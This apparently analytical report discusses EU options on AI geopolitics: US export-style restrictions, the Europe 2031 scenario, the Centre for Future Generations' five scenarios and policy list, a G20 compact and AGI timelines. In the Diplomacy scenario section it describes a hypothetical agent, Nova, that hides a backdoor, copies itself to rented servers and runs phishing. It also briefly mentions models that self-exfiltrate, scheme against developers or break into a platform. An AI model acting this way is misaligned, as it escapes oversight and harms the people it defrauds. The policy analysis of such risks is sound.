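The American order came a day after Europe 2031 (2026) was published. In this scenario, Europe loses control of its future by failing to keep up with AI. Washington starts to ration the best AI by country in 2029 and demands control of ASML in 2031. Juijn and Bakker, who co-wrote the AGI report, are listed as authors of the scenario. Negele, who says he also worked on it, is not listed, and neither is Özcan.

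The paper proposes that Europe host tens of gigawatts of computing power, partly through deals with American companies. It also recommends forming a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, reforming labour markets and investing in robotics.

The June order confirmed only part of the scenario, though some people took it as proof that the scenario was right. In the scenario, the United States rations AI because computing power is scarce. The real order cited national security and covered two models from one company. It also applied to people by nationality, so European data centres would not have kept the models available. Negele argues that Europe could make Washington more careful by threatening to shut down American-owned data centres on its territory.

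In the same debate with Jahangir, Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, agreed that Europe is dangerously dependent but thought Europe 2031 would make the problem worse. The same few American companies dominate cloud computing, have close ties to the leading models and compete with their own European customers. DeepL, a German translation company that trains its own models, still turned to Amazon's cloud to serve customers worldwide. More American data centres in Europe would leave those companies in control.

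Kaltheuner also questioned the cost of Europe 2031's goal of about 15 per cent of the world's computing power by 2031, which she estimated would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany consumed in 2024. She doubted that mutual dependence would restrain the United States, because Europe's energy trade with Russia had not prevented war. Negele replied that computing power would matter even if models became interchangeable, and that most of the money would be private.

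Others would rather lead through rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, rejected copying America's huge data centres and autonomous models because of the "safety consequences", according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*. In November, three civil society groups asked EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully, with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims itself, and argued that enforcement would help European companies.

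From this point of view, deregulation gives away the one form of influence that Europe already has over American developers. If the EU keeps postponing its rules, companies will learn to wait rather than comply. This is a good argument against weakening the duties on general-purpose models, but Europe 2031 does not propose that. It strongly supports the code of practice, and mainly calls for faster permits for data centres and more flexible labour markets.

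Strict enforcement would give the EU more influence over what American companies sell in Europe, but it would not stop another order like the one in June. Data centres might give Europe something to bargain with, but only if European governments were willing to shut them down and lose the services they provide. Kaltheuner's proposal to make it easier to switch between models and cloud providers is less dramatic and would take time. But a company that could move to another model within days would lose much less if it were cut off from one, whoever was ahead in AI by then.

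## What should the EU do internationally while the course of AI is uncertain?

The EU should favour foreign policies that would still be useful if AI progress stalled or sped up, or if a few companies came to control it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) takes this approach in its advice to Europe, which includes closer partnerships with countries in a similar position, such as Britain, Canada and Japan. The December 2025 AGI report that Özcan co-wrote adds that the Commission needs a plan, which a small team of experts should spend six months preparing.

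### Five futures instead of one forecast

Özcan and Fabio Marinello, her colleague at the Centre for Future Generations, presented the five scenarios in Brussels on 14 October 2025. The scenarios are published online in the Centre's *The future of AI*. BlueDot Impact's announcement for the talk, *AI Futures*, doesn't give her views on EU foreign policy, so the scenarios are a better guide.

The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025. They began with 25 factors that could change the course of AI and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents could speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, had a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

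Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations team discarded those that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them using comments from experts outside the AI industry. They ended up with five scenarios, each with two endings.

The team chose not to assign probabilities to the five scenarios, so readers cannot tell which one deserves the most preparation. They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because they found misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think such futures unlikely. A policy that works in all five scenarios could therefore still fail in a plausible future outside them.

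Even so, five scenarios are a better basis for policy than one. Özcan and colleagues list their assumptions at the start of each scenario. In July 2026, a critic of Europe 2031, the single-scenario story about Europe's decline, complained that its argument rested on unstated assumptions.

### How much room would Europe have?

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data and AI improves slowly. Europe nearly catches up by building on open models, and countries work through the OECD on a voluntary framework against bioterrorism. In one ending, however, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an American open-weight model, and cyberattacks spread until the EU, the United States and China pass matching bans on publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

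Europe can safely refuse American demands only if it has alternatives to American services. In the Big AI scenario, where a few American companies dominate, Europe resists American pressure in both endings. In the first, a European company has trained a competitive model on a European-built cluster. One American company carries out its threat to leave, but the other four stay. In the second, Europe has no good alternative, and when American companies pause their services across the EU, Europeans struggle to keep essential digital services running.

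In Arms Race, the United States and China run secret military AI projects. The United States stops European companies from selling chipmaking tools and parts to China, without warning the EU. Europe gains real influence only if a nuclear standoff over Taiwan ends in a truce. Neither side trusts the other to keep the truce, so the EU and several neutral countries mediate, and outside auditors move into data centres and chip plants. The EU then wins agreement to build its own advanced AI, arguing that it cannot monitor what it does not understand. In the other ending, war breaks out and Europe plays no part in the story.

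Europe has the least room to act in Takeoff, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. (The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a similar scenario with almost the same name.) The EU moves closer to China, and a Chinese developer consults EU policymakers before openly releasing superintelligent models. Terrorists then use one of these models, with its safeguards removed, to plan a biological attack. Europe has already led an international effort on biosecurity, but the terrorists find a laboratory that still makes DNA without screening orders. Consulting EU officials before a release does little good if they cannot judge whether the model is safe.

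### What would bring governments to agree?

In the scenario Diplomacy, an American developer reveals in 2026 that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but most policymakers are not. That September, Britain and Canada hold a summit on AI security, where a working group starts to study how to verify future treaties. Britain later urges the G7 democracies to fund safety research together but gets no firm commitments, partly because the US government sees little value in sharing intelligence with the EU, whose AI industry lags behind.

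This changes after an accident in late 2027, when a user tells Nova, a popular American AI agent, to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova uses a backdoor it had hidden earlier in its developer's systems, copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through phishing, before its developer and the American authorities shut it down. The damage is small, but the public can easily understand what happened, and governments hold an emergency summit in Washington within months.

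Europe's main contribution is computing power. The Commission pledges 35 per cent of its gigafactories' capacity to safety research under a new body known as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The pledge helps persuade leading companies to share their alignment techniques, methods for making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. But in the next agreement, in 2029, the United States and China alone agree to restrict the public release of more capable models and ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Their companies keep developing stronger models internally.

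In the better ending, researchers learn to detect when a model is deceiving them. European academics then help find a reliable way to prevent models from scheming against their developers. In 2031, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that requires advanced developers to hold a licence, pay a 25 per cent tax and accept IAEA inspections. The signatories review a common capability threshold every year, which is close to what Behrens and Özcan wanted from the Paris summit.

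In the worse ending, the restrictions keep the best models inside American and Chinese companies. Academics and safety institutes elsewhere can test only older models, which may not be advanced enough to hide deception. The US and China start loosening the pause in 2031.

The Commission makes the same pledge of computing power in both endings, but that power would be far less useful to researchers who could not study the best models. The EU should therefore negotiate for access to those models when it offers computing power, and before the superpowers agree to keep them private.

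The scenario assumes, rather than shows, that an accident would lead to cooperation. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and governments have not signed any agreement comparable to the one in the scenario since.

### Policies that work in more than one future

*AI Preparedness* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives advice based on the scenarios, but Özcan did not write it. The interactive edition credits David Janků, Bogerd, Luka Ignac, Reddel, Juijn and Marinello.

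Seven CFG staff scored more than forty options for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and usefulness in each scenario, and each chose a top ten. They kept twenty, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of them saw serious risks in particular scenarios. Seven of the twenty are about leading global governance, including promoting the EU's code of practice abroad, creating a real CERN for AI and building tools to verify international agreements.

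The Centre for Future Generations warns against adopting only some of the options, because they depend on one another. A CERN for AI would need the computing power that another option is meant to provide. But the staff scored each option separately, and they admit that their method does not capture such connections. An option that looks sound in all five scenarios could still disappoint if governments adopted only half the list, which seems more likely than adopting all of it.

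One of the seven options is a partnership with "AI bridge powers" (Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India). These countries have strong technology industries but, like the EU, no assured access to the best models. CFG considers the partnership essential in the Arms Race scenario, where members would pool their chip expertise and supplies so that neither superpower could isolate one of them. In Big AI, they would buy together to stop a dominant company from extracting different concessions from each. In Plateau, they would share the work of putting AI to use, and in Diplomacy they would coordinate their positions on safety and verification. CFG expects less from the partnership in Takeoff, because AI would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate, though existing ties would help in an emergency.

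The partnership is less risky than the verification tools, which would be useful only if both the United States and China accepted them. But some of its members depend on the United States more than others. CFG counts a £31 billion technology deal with the United States among Britain's strengths, but according to the headline of a newspaper article it cites, the United States had put the deal on hold. A government that hopes to revive such a deal may hesitate to bargain hard with American companies.

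### Montreal and the Manchester Compact

The EU has begun to strengthen one of these partnerships. At their summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026, Canada and the European Union (2026) launched an "Alliance for the Future", promising more integrated supply chains and closer coordination in the G7 and G20. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and von der Leyen also raised the idea of associate membership, according to BNN Bloomberg's *PM Carney, von der Leyen float ‘associate member’ status at Canada-EU summit* (2026).

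Closer ties with Canada would be useful whether AI stalled or took off, so the alliance fits CFG's approach. It would do less for Europe's access to hardware. CFG lists Canada's strengths as research talent and closeness to American markets, while a European computing cluster would need memory chips from South Korea and materials and equipment from Japan.

Britain has a broader plan for its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The EU is a full member of the G20, though not of the UN General Assembly, so it can negotiate the compact in its own right. It can also offer the AI Act as a working example, since the Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models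 to report serious incidents.

But the United States is a G20 member too, and its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI, so the final text may be weak. The EU and the bridge powers could start sharing incident reports among themselves without waiting for that text. If a model escaped from a test environment, for example, the first government to learn of it could alert the others, and the EU would depend less on company blog posts. They would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to protect companies' confidential information, which is probably easier than agreeing on a risk threshold.

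### Why recommend another report?

Negele and colleagues recommended that the Commission President order an AGI Preparedness Report. They deliberately avoided listing measures because mistakes would be expensive. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres might seem essential now but wasteful if developers later change how they build AI. AGI would also affect economic, social, defence and foreign policy at once, so separate plans could easily conflict.

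Negele and colleagues model their proposed report on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi had the Commission President's backing, a team of 11 Commission experts and the freedom to recommend measures that governments disliked. Negele and colleagues want the same independence, with a named owner and a timeline for each action. They would also recruit specialists from the leading AI companies, perhaps at several times normal EU salaries. The lead author would finish the report within six months and present it to the European Council, where national leaders meet.

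The last of the three questions the report would address is how Europe can strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity. On the practical side, the lead author would examine whether the EU could use trade agreements or access to energy as bargaining chips, when it should be deliberately vague towards China, and whether it could help the United States and China verify a deal. The question also covers what kind of world Europe wants. Negele and colleagues list possibilities as different as a global pause beyond agreed risk thresholds, a single international AGI project and support for American dominance.

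Experts can work out what each of these futures would require, but only governments can choose between them. Member states that want a closer partnership with Washington may choose a different future from those that want more independence.

### Is there time?

Negele and colleagues acknowledge that a year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has also warned, in *The closing window for AI governance*, that rules take years while AI changes rapidly.

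Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They base this judgement on surveys, forecasting platforms and models, some of them already old. In a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, forecasts based on explicit models put the chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030 at about 8 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for those based on personal judgement.

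Some prominent forecasters now expect very advanced AI sooner, with a good chance of it before 2030. AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence, which in the scenario would otherwise arrive in 2030. The same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. These forecasters do not use Negele and colleagues' definition, and they do not represent a consensus.

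A report commissioned in January 2027 would be ready in July. Those six months would hardly matter if AGI came in 2035, but they would be half the remaining time if it came at the end of 2027. The EU should therefore start on measures it would need under almost any plan, and use the report to settle the most expensive choices, such as how many data centres to build.

CFG has already moved in this direction. Janků, Juijn and Reddel co-wrote the AGI report and helped write the later list of twenty options. CFG thinks the EU should start six of these at once, including hiring AI experts into government and funding safety research.

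Whether von der Leyen has taken up the proposal is unconfirmed. If she had done so as soon as it came out, the report would have been due in mid-June 2026, within days of the American order that cut off Anthropic's best models. That month, Juijn told Science|Business that Europe was still "very unprepared".
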